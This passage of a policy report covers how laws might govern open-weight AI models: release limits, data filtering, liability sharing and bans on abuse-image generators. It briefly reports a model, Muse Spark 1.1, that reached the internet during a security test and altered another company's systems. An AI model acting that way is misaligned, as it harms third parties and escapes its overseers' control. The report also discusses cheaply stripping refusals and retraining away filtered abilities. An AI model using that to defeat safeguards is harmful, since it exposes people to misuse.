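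Suppose M completes 5 of 100 dangerous hacking tasks with its refusals in place and 60 without them, and a regulator sets the limit at 50. A hosted M would pass as long as L's controls held, but an open-weight M would fail because users could remove its refusals. Tse and colleagues would also set a lower limit for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer cannot respond to misuse after release.

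They also recommend comparing a new model with what people can already get. If another downloadable model completes 58 of the tasks, M adds little by completing 60, and blocking its release would do little to protect anyone. This comparison keeps regulators from attributing existing dangers to M. But if each new model beats the last by two tasks, ten releases raise the total by 20, even though no single release looks important. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reviewing the cumulative change periodically. A fixed limit would address it more directly, if people could agree on the number.

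### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can first host a model, or give its weights to a small group of researchers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of this kind, in which a developer must demonstrate safety before each further step toward openness.

Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model as a hosted service. The company could have stopped the release at any point before it published the full weights, which it did only after completing its safety evaluations.

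The delay gave defenders some time, but it did not make the published model, GLM-5.3, harmless. Epoch AI later found that it could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. A law that requires a staged release must therefore also specify what result would prevent the final stage. Otherwise, the developer may treat the stages as a waiting period.

Some developers could stop short of full public release and let only approved users download the weights. This preserves much of the value for research, but the developer has to trust every recipient, since any of them could pass the weights on.

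### Removing dangerous training material

A model that refuses a dangerous request can still have the ability to fulfil it, and a user may be able to unlock that ability. Some developers therefore remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available for open weights, but they note that researchers do not yet know exactly which material produces which abilities, and that a user can still give the model dangerous documents to work from.

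Moonshot tried a version of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot identified two sources: security material in the general training data, and security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

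It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The in-house test asked each model to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Attacks completed |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
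| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier considers the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests. One likely reason for the limited effect is that finding and exploiting flaws takes many of the same skills as understanding and repairing code, skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. K3.1 Pro also appears to share K3's base, so the cuts would have left K3's existing knowledge in place.

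The choice of test matters too. On a different set of tasks, the US standards agency NIST found that K3 failed in all 41 attempts to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. A regulator could not compare results if each developer chose its own test.

Moonshot said it did not want an open release to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. By its own figures, the uncut version would have been about five points better at these attacks than DeepSeek's model, while the released version was about five points worse. The cuts therefore kept Moonshot from raising the level of hacking ability available for download,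 at least on this test. But Moonshot's standard loosens as closed models improve, so it does not limit how capable open models may become.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison between versions of a model trained with and without the dangerous material. This would be a sensible legal duty for large developers, since it would show how much removing the material achieved. But it could be expensive if a developer had to train a second version just for the comparison.

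Further training may also restore an ability that was removed by filtering the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data removal in specialised biology models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about those proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model tested. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models.

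Other research looks more encouraging, mostly because it makes a different comparison. *DETER*, a November 2026 paper, cites earlier work in which data removal withstood extensive attempts at retraining. Maiwald and colleagues agree that removal takes far more computing to undo than safeguards added after training, but estimate that reversing it in one earlier language model would still have cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already had suitable data. *DETER* examines whether developers can make a model harder to retrain on a subject by using the excluded material during training instead of leaving it out.

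Data removal is therefore worth requiring as one precaution among several, but a regulator should not accept it as proof that a model is safe to publish. Removal works best when the missing material is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also restricting access to dangerous data or to the models themselves.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made open weights the subject of a public dispute. K3 performed nearly as well as leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and some US officials considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. PPC Land initially counted 77 signatories, and the list later grew to more than 200. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but later signed, while Anthropic did not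 sign.

The letter argues on economic grounds that open weights let a company such as Firm F build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. Several cloud companies can then compete to run the same model, which lowers prices and keeps customers from becoming locked into one supplier. In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Mike Masnick adds that restrictions would lead developers around the world to build on open models from outside the United States.

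Researchers need a model's weights for some studies of how it works internally. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Instead of releasing the weights publicly, a developer could give them only to vetted researchers, but someone would have to choose those researchers, and a developer might leave out its critics.

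Privacy matters most to users such as Clinic D, which can keep patients' messages on its own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for analysing sensitive data, for regulated work and for authorised security testing. Most of these users do not need the most capable model. A rule confined to the most dangerous models would leave them many options, although some security testers would lose the tools they most wanted.

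The dispute over security is harder to settle. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent testers will find flaws that one company would miss. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The UK's AI Security Institute is more worried about open models' growing hacking abilities and warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

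Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a company statement on 27 July. He denied ever having advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

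Amodei rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where an attacker might use a capable model to develop a weapon quickly while a defence took years. The letter's argument is stronger for software, because a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. Amodei wants testing before release to settle such questions, but tests measure what a model can do, and a regulator would still have to judge whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

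Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open-weight one, so it would gain from restrictions on its open competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said that this had never been his goal. Nvidia, which organised the letter, also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that people need to run open models, so such interests prove little either way.

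The Next Web makes a more substantial criticism. When a US export-control order restricted Anthropic's own models in June, the company objected that the capability was widely available from other developers. According to the outlet, the July letter makes the same argument, that a restriction removes a capability only from people who follow the rules. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models is consistent with this argument, but his support for mandatory testing is harder to reconcile with it, at least if a model that fails the test may not be released.

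### The same rules for open and closed models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes both a general ban on open models and exempting them from safety reviews. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, but MacCarthy sees that as no reason to test it less rigorously.

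MacCarthy is clearly right about accidents like this one, which can happen without anyone tampering with the model. Some opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He answers that people can also defeat closed models' safeguards, and that this is no reason to leave them out. Most users will never try to remove an open model's safeguards, so Clinic D still benefits. His comparison is weaker for deliberate misuse, because a company that hosts its model can notice an abusive customer and cut off access.

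The same rule can also affect open and closed models very differently. In the hacking example, M completed 5 tasks with its safeguards and 60 without them, against a limit of 50. If the regulator tests M as L's customers would use it, M passes whether or not L publishes the weights, but the test doesn't measure what M can do once someone removes the safeguards from a downloaded copy. If the regulator tests each form of release under realistic conditions, L may sell access to M but may not publish its weights. Supporters of open weights could fairly call that a ban on the most capable open models. It would still be better than a ban on all open models, because developers could release any open model that stayed below the limit.

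MacCarthy accepts that mandatory reviews would require banning models that fail, and thinks governments could enforce the ban through hosts and cloud companies. Developers abroad are a further difficulty. Amodei believes testing would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. MacCarthy would give Chinese developers a reason to take part by making compliance a condition of selling in the United States. That would put pressure on a company such as Moonshot, which also sells a hosted service, but much less on a developer that only gives its weights away.

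## Sharing liability after harm

The duties described so far apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Lab L must document Model M even if M never makes a serious mistake. Liability begins when someone has suffered a loss and asks a court to make another party pay for it. It compensates the victim and gives companies a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought to require. But the victim has to work out who caused the harm, prove it, and collect the money.

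### Fault, defects and shares

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Economists often express reasonable care as a comparison. Omitting a precaution is careless if:

cost of the precaution < expected harm it would prevent

In the earlier cost example, L's filter cost $2 million a year and prevented $6 million of harm while L hosted M, so L would be careless to host M without it. Once users could download M and remove the filter, it prevented only $2 million of harm, and L would have a fair defence for leaving it out. The victim might then argue that L was careless to publish the weights at all, which is much harder for a court to decide.

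Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, however careful it was. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, which may take most of the effort in a case about a model that gives different answers to the same question.

When several parties are to blame, a court can use comparative fault, which assigns each party, sometimes including the victim, a percentage of the fault. For example, under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Comparative fault as measure of damages* (2017), a victim's own fault reduces the award in a product case but does not rule it out. In many places, each defendant then pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can instead collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and the defendants must settle the shares among themselves.

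### Who pays when Firm F cannot

A patient of Clinic D receives a dangerous dose on the system's advice and suffers a $1,000,000 loss. The court assigns 60% of the fault to L, which knew M was unreliable on doses but did not document this. It assigns 30% to Firm F, whose retraining weakened M's refusals, and 10% to D, whose staff did not check the advice. F is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Thousands of dollars | L pays | F pays | D pays | Patient recovers |
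|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| F insolvent, separate shares | 600 | 0 | 100 | 700 |
| F insolvent, joint liability | 857 | 0 | 143 | 1,000 |
| F insolvent, L out of reach, separate shares | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| F insolvent, L out of reach, joint liability | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The patient bears the missing $300,000 under separate shares, while L and D bear it under joint liability. In the table, L and D are assumed to split it in proportion to their fault, six to one, but in some legal systems whoever paid the patient may have to bear all of F's share.

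Joint liability is easy to defend when the developer can be made to pay, since the developer and the clinic were both at fault and the patient was not. It looks harsher if the developer is a foreign laboratory that ignores the lawsuit, because a clinic with a tenth of the fault then pays all the damages. Open-weight models make this more likely, because a clinic can use a model whose developer it has never dealt with and perhaps could not find.

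The prospect of insolvency also weakens F's incentive to prevent the accident. Suppose F would be solely liable for a $1,000,000 loss, and a $20,000 test would cut the chance of that loss from 10% to 5%. The test prevents $50,000 of expected harm, so it is worth running. But if F has only $50,000, it can't lose more than that in court, and the test lowers its expected payment by just $2,500, so F won't run it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A large company can deliberately create one by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. A big enough disaster would make even a leading laboratory judgment-proof.

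One remedy is compulsory insurance, since an insurer has its own money at stake and may refuse to cover F without the test. Joint liability can also give the solvent companies a reason to check on the others. If L sold F access to a hosted model, it could demand proof of insurance first. L cannot do that with people who download M, so for open weights these remedies mainly put pressure on D, which can at least choose whose version to use.

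### Colorado's change of rule

Colorado chose separate shares for most injury cases long before it had an AI law. Under Colorado Revised Statutes' *Civil liability cases*, each defendant pays no more than the share of damages that matches its percentage of the fault. *Application of the Pro Rata Liability Statute* traces the rule to a 1986 reform package, which kept joint liability for people who deliberately conspire to do wrong. In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), the Colorado Court of Appeals applied the rule even to environmental damage that the trial court had found impossible to divide. The patient in the example would therefore probably recover $700,000 if injured in Colorado.

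Colorado's first AI act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), did not change this. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and limited the developer's duty to risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it, and it had no rule for dividing damages. A comparison table in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists joint and several liability as part of the 2024 act, but the signed text does not include it.

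The confusion may come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025), a bill introduced in a special session that August. It would have overridden the 1986 rule by making the developer and deployer jointly and severally liable whenever the deployer's use of a system facilitated a violation of law. To avoid liability, the developer would have had to prove that the deployer had misused the system and that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. The developer would also have had to show either that it neither intended nor could have foreseen the misuse, or that it had specifically disallowed the misuse in its disclosures. The version that the governor signed on 28 August left out these provisions and only postponed the 2024 act to 30 June 2026, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

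Legislators negotiated the replacement, SB 26-189, under pressure from xAI's lawsuit and a federal executive order that criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court suspended enforcement of the 2024 act because the state was likely to replace it, not because of the merits of xAI's case. The new bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

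The enacted text requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and creates no new joint liability. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the tool in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The tool must also have materially influenced the decision that broke the law.

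Suppose the hiring tool that the software firm sold to the Denver employer unlawfully disfavours older applicants. The firm then shares the liability. But if the employer uses the same rankings to decide whom to lay off, a use the firm never offered, the firm owes nothing under this rule, even though the flaw is the same. That is reasonable if the firm could not have expected the second use, but less so if it knew that its customers commonly used the tool this way and kept that use out of its sales material.

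The statute bans contracts that shift these losses, with a matching exception. The firm may enforce a clause making the employer cover the firm's costs if the employer used the tool in a way the firm had not intended and the firm had met its documentation duties. Both companies may also insure themselves.

The fault rule covers only discrimination claims, so the patient with the wrong dose cannot use it. It does apply to clinics and hospitals subject to federal health-privacy law, although the Colorado General Assembly exempted them from most of the statute's sections. The order suspending enforcement binds the state, so it probably does not stop a private claimant from using the fault rule in a suit under older discrimination law.

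### The EU's Product Liability Directive

If the system was defective, the patient would do better under the EU's new rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, it covers harm to natural persons from products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If L had published M in November, the old rules would still govern M, but a new version that F uploaded in January could come under the new ones.

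Lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product under the old directive. The European Union's new directive classifies it as one, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Bare information and source code are still not products. The new directive does not mention model weights, but a component can be intangible, so a court would probably regard a model built into D's system as a component.

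D is a manufacturer here because it developed the system, even though it did so only for its own use. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can recover the full sum from either L or D. If nobody liable can pay, a member state may, but need not, compensate the victim through a national scheme. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove.

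Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the product's purpose and risk, not on the European Commission's one-third rule on computing. F's $11,000 of medical training might therefore count as substantial. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. F would find it difficult to prove this because its training adjusted all 400 billion of M's parameters.

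F could answer that L was still in control. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it, and L's licence lets anyone modify M. L would reply that permitting changes in general is not the same as approving this one. The recitals give L some support, since under them a manufacturer does not consent to an addition just by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. Courts will have to decide how far that reasoning extends to an open licence.

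The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describe free and open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many open-weight models may not fit this description, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) points out that supplying software without charge can still count as commercial if the supplier receives personal data in exchange. L would have trouble claiming the exclusion if it published M to attract customers to its paid service.

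When a company builds a product on a model that a hobbyist gave away outside any business, the company alone is liable for defects and cannot share the damages with the hobbyist. This protects volunteers and puts the risk on the business that chose the component.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, a companion to the Product Liability Directive, to help people who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a proven fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The withdrawal leaves the largest gap for harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as discrimination and purely financial loss. A job applicant in the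 EU who is rejected by a biased tool must rely on discrimination and data-protection law and on national rules about damages.

### American bills for and against developers

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable for a system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. If a product broke a safety regulation, it would be defective with respect to the risk that regulation covered, but obeying the regulation would not guarantee that the product was safe.

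A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the dosing case, D might owe F's $300,000 as well as anything it owed for its own carelessness. D could then try to recover the $300,000 from F, but F has no money. The bill leaves unclear what happens when, as here, one developer can pay and another cannot. Its clause on joint fault is also unclear. Each party would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which sounds much like separate shares.

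The bill requires foreign developers, before offering a system in the United States, to appoint an agent there who can receive legal papers. This would make a company such as Moonshot easier to sue, although not necessarily easier to collect damages from.

Supporters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* argue that product liability already covers everything from car brakes to aspirin. However, a defect is harder to define in a model that drafts contracts and gives medical advice than in brakes, which have a single function that a court can assess.

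In March 2026, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that takes a similar approach. Her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give developers a duty to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. It would let federal and state authorities and private parties sue over defective design and failure to warn.

The White House took the opposite position the same month, asking Congress in its legislative recommendations to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The argument is that the third party should be held responsible for its own conduct, and that fifty states could otherwise make it too risky to offer a general-purpose model at all. The recommendation is brief and leaves unclear whether "penalise" covers damages paid to victims as well as fines.

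Such a shield would not help L if the patient given the wrong dose sued, because nobody in that case used M unlawfully. It would matter if a stranger stripped M's safeguards and used it to break into a hospital's computers. The hacker would probably be anonymous or penniless, so the hospital would bear the loss unless it could sue L.

### Whether the first developer should have foreseen it

Without a shield, the hospital would have to show that L should have expected this kind of misuse. Removing M's refusals is easy and predictable, so L has little excuse if M could already attack computer networks when L published it. L has a much better defence if the stranger taught M to hack using data that L never had.

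Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But the bill does not count a change as a substantial modification if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. An open licence authorises many changes, and developers of open-weight models can expect users to remove the models' refusals. Read literally, the exception would therefore protect these developers least.

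Foreseeing a misuse does not by itself make a company liable for it, just as knife makers are not liable merely for knowing that some buyers will stab people. The hospital would also need to identify something L should have done differently, such as removing hacking material from the training data or keeping M hosted, and prove that this would have prevented the attack. In the earlier testing example, M completed 60 dangerous tasks without its safeguards and a rival open model completed 58. L could argue that the hacker would have used the rival model instead, and the rival's developer could make the same argument about M.

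No court appears to have decided such a case for an open-weight model. The nearest American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against both the chatbot company and Google, as the alleged maker of a component. The claim against Google relied on allegations that it had played a substantial part in building its model into the app. L did not help F, or an anonymous hacker, build its model into a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the allegations never went to trial.

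A Supreme Court decision from June 2025 also favours developers. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico argued that American gun makers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels by supplying dealers they knew to be unreliable. The court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, because knowing in general that some dealers break the law does not amount to helping them. The court was applying the test for aiding a crime, under a 2005 statute that shields gun makers from most such suits. An ordinary negligence claim against L would not have to meet that test.

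A hospital suing L today would therefore have an arguable case that the harm was foreseeable, but a weak case that L caused it. Its case would be strongest if M was clearly more dangerous than any other downloadable model and L had published M without testing a copy with its safeguards removed.

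## Choosing which acts to forbid

A victim can claim damages only after the harm, and may then find nobody who can pay. A legislature that considers certain models too dangerous to circulate can instead forbid people to develop, release, host, possess or use them. Which of these acts it forbids matters little while one developer holds the only copy, because stopping that developer is enough to stop everyone else, but once other people have copies, each ban applies to different people.

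### Whom each ban reaches

Suppose a legislature bans Model M after 10,000 people have downloaded it. Three websites offer the weights, and 20 of the downloaders use M to commit crimes.

| Forbidden act | Whom the ban reaches | What the authority must show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Anyone who trains or retrains M from now on | That training took place, often on private machines | Existing weights keep working |
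| Release | Lab L, if it publishes M again | That L supplied M, which is public | Other people can pass copies on |
| Hosting | The three websites | That a site offers the files and, usually, knows what they are | Copies move to other sites or pass directly between users |
| Possession | All 10,000 holders | That a person has the files and, usually, knows what they are | 9,980 harmless holders become offenders |
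| Use | The 20 criminals | What someone did with M, perhaps at home | Police usually act after the harm |

A criminal law normally applies only to acts committed after it takes effect, so the legislature cannot punish L for having already trained and published M. It can ban possession of M, though, even for people who already have copies, because possession continues after the ban begins. Someone who lawfully downloaded M in spring breaks the law if they still have the files when the ban takes effect in autumn.

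A ban on release is the easiest to enforce, since L publishes under its own name and anyone can see the upload. But L's compliance matters much less once other people have the files. A ban on every act of supply would also cover a stranger who re-uploads M, but not people who keep their copies to themselves.

Only a possession offence covers every copy, but this breadth is also the main objection to it. Clinic D, for example, would have to delete the system it uses with patients. The law would need exceptions for police officers who seize copies of M and for researchers who test it. A fair offence must also depend on what the holder knew, which is easier to prove for a file named for its purpose than for an unlabelled copy of M.

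A ban on use avoids most of these problems, and the law does not have to define a class of models. In England and Wales, for example, an offence covers anyone who creates a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asks someone else to, whatever tool they use. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 6 February 2026. However, police may learn of such an image only after someone has shared it.

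A possession offence is therefore easiest to justify for models with almost no lawful use, such as those built to produce images of child abuse. Bans on publishing or holding general-purpose weights are also more open to free-speech challenges.

### The EU's imagery ban

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The ban therefore covers release and use, but not possession or hosting. Under recital 12 of the amending regulation, providers may still develop the technical ability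 to generate such material.

A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material. A provider without that intent also breaks the ban if two conditions hold. First, the system's design, training or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Second, the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

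In recital 12, the European Union lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article itself is stricter, requiring safeguards to prevent the material "reliably". If people made a million attempts a year to get such images from a hosted service and its filter stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still succeed. The Act does not specify an acceptable failure rate, so a regulator would have to compare the filter with the best that other companies use.

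The rule for deployers is narrower, because a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to generate the prohibited material. An advertising agency may use an image generator with no safeguards to make pictures of shoes, even if the generator's provider broke the law by selling it. The agency also does not break the ban if the system generates a prohibited image by accident. But an employee who gets around the safeguards of a lawful system to make prohibited images for the agency would break the ban.

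People who use a system privately do not count as deployers, so making abuse images at home is largely left to national criminal law, which the recitals leave in place. This is a considerable gap in a ban on tools that many people use privately, and it means the Act mostly restricts suppliers.

The ban on intimate material also covers only material that looks real. It excludes cartoons, as well as edits that do not increase exposure, such as changing the background of an existing picture. A company may offer a system for making explicit images of real people who consent, but under recital 12 the system should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

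People who test whether a system produces illegal images may have to produce some themselves. For child abuse material, the Act makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which can cover police work and compliance testing, so testers' protection may differ between member states. The ban on intimate images has no matching exception, but testers can avoid the problem by using photographs of adults who have consented.

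### Safeguards after an open release

Recital 12 makes an allowance for developers that can no longer monitor or repair copies of their models. It requires only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". If L had published an image generator that people were abusing, L could reasonably have to correct the weights, stop offering the faulty version, warn downloaders, and report abusive derivatives to Host H, but it would not have to retrieve every copy.

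Recital 12 does not make the same explicit allowance for safeguards that L should have built in before release. Those safeguards have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, at least where the attempts need no significant technical modification. Removing sexual images from the training data is therefore much more valuable than adding a separate filter, which downloaders can leave out.

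A court could be stricter with L than recital 12 suggests. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The article requires safeguards that correct misuse as well as prevent it, so on a strict reading, a developer that had given up every means of correcting misuse would fail the test once anyone misused its system. That reading would nearly ban the open release of capable image generators, and the reference to open-source releases suggests that legislators did not intend this.

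The ban applies to AI systems, and weights alone are only a model. A download that includes software for typing requests and viewing pictures is probably a system. If L published only the weights and left others to write that software, L could argue that the ban did not apply to it. The person who added the software and offered the result would then be the provider, which is a poor outcome if that person is an anonymous hobbyist and L made all the decisions about training.

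### Three image generators

An app that "undresses" people in photographs is the simplest case. Because of its purpose, supplying it is unlawful unless it has a reliable way to obtain the consent of the person shown, and supplying it for pictures of children is unlawful even with consent. Describing it as an art tool would not help the seller much, because the app would still produce the images easily and without adequate safeguards. It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who later uploads an unchanged copy, since the app is already on the market.

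A general image generator is harder to judge. Suppose L makes Model P and releases it with software for running it. L has probably broken the ban if it trained P on unfiltered data and the only safeguard is a filter that users can turn off in the settings. L has probably complied if it removed all sexual images from the training data and a user would need a large new collection of such images to restore P's ability to generate them.

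Many releases will fall between these two versions of P. P may have learned enough to make the images but also to refuse, and someone may then remove the refusals. Neither the article nor recital 12 defines "significant technical modification", and this change takes very little computing but has a large effect on what P will produce. The better measure of significance is probably how difficult the change is for an ordinary user, since the rule concerns foreseeable misuse. By that measure, L's position can worsen after release, because once someone publishes a version of P without refusals, other people only have to download it.

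The third case is an add-on file, or adapter, that someone has trained to make P produce abusive images. An adapter might contain 120 million numbers, 1% as many as P. At two bytes each, that is 240 megabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about two seconds. The person who trained the adapter need not distribute P, because users can lawfully download P from H.

The adapter's only purpose is to make illegal images, but it does nothing by itself, so it is hard to call it an AI system. Its author would break the EU ban by packaging it with P as a finished app, but perhaps not by uploading the adapter alone. L could argue that adding the adapter is a significant technical modification and that L is therefore not responsible for the result. If both arguments succeed, the EU ban covers neither the adapter's author nor L, and only national criminal law can cover what they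 did.

### The UK offence

The United Kingdom has created an offence that directly covers image models altered to produce child sexual abuse images. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The law already banned the images but not the altered models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes abuse images, found an anonymous web page linking to models for generating images of 128 named victims. It also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

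Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. This includes things for "facilitating" their creation. A thing can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so it does not matter whether an adapter counts as a model or a system. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence can also apply to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

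A person who holds the file has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was for and had no reason to suspect it. They also have a defence if someone sent them the file unasked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Possession is easier to prosecute because the prosecution does not have to prove that the holder knew the file's purpose, but someone with a mislabelled file has to prove their own innocence. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a tool, where the person's purpose is part of the offence.

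Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the online-safety regulator, Ofcom. A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. The Act has no general defence for academic research, although a separate part lets a minister authorise organisations to hold such tools for testing. A university team without that authorisation would have to argue that its work served to prevent or detect crime.

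L could publish P with a weak filter without committing this offence, because L did not make P for creating abuse images. The government's factsheet confirms that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not punish developers for such misuse. The UK and EU rules therefore have almost opposite gaps:

| | Supplying it under the EU ban | Keeping a private copy under the EU ban | UK child-image offence |
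|---|---|---|---|
| App built to make abuse images | Forbidden | Not covered | Supply and possession forbidden |
| Model P with a filter that users can turn off | Probably forbidden if P comes with software to run it | Not covered | Not covered unless someone adapts P for abuse |
| Add-on file that makes P produce abuse images | Doubtful unless packaged with P | Not covered | Supply and possession forbidden |

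The offence's scope varies slightly within the UK. Parliament created parallel offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish one in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers only tools for making photographs or images that look like photographs. Elsewhere in the UK, the offence also covers tools for making certain drawings and other non-photographic images of children.

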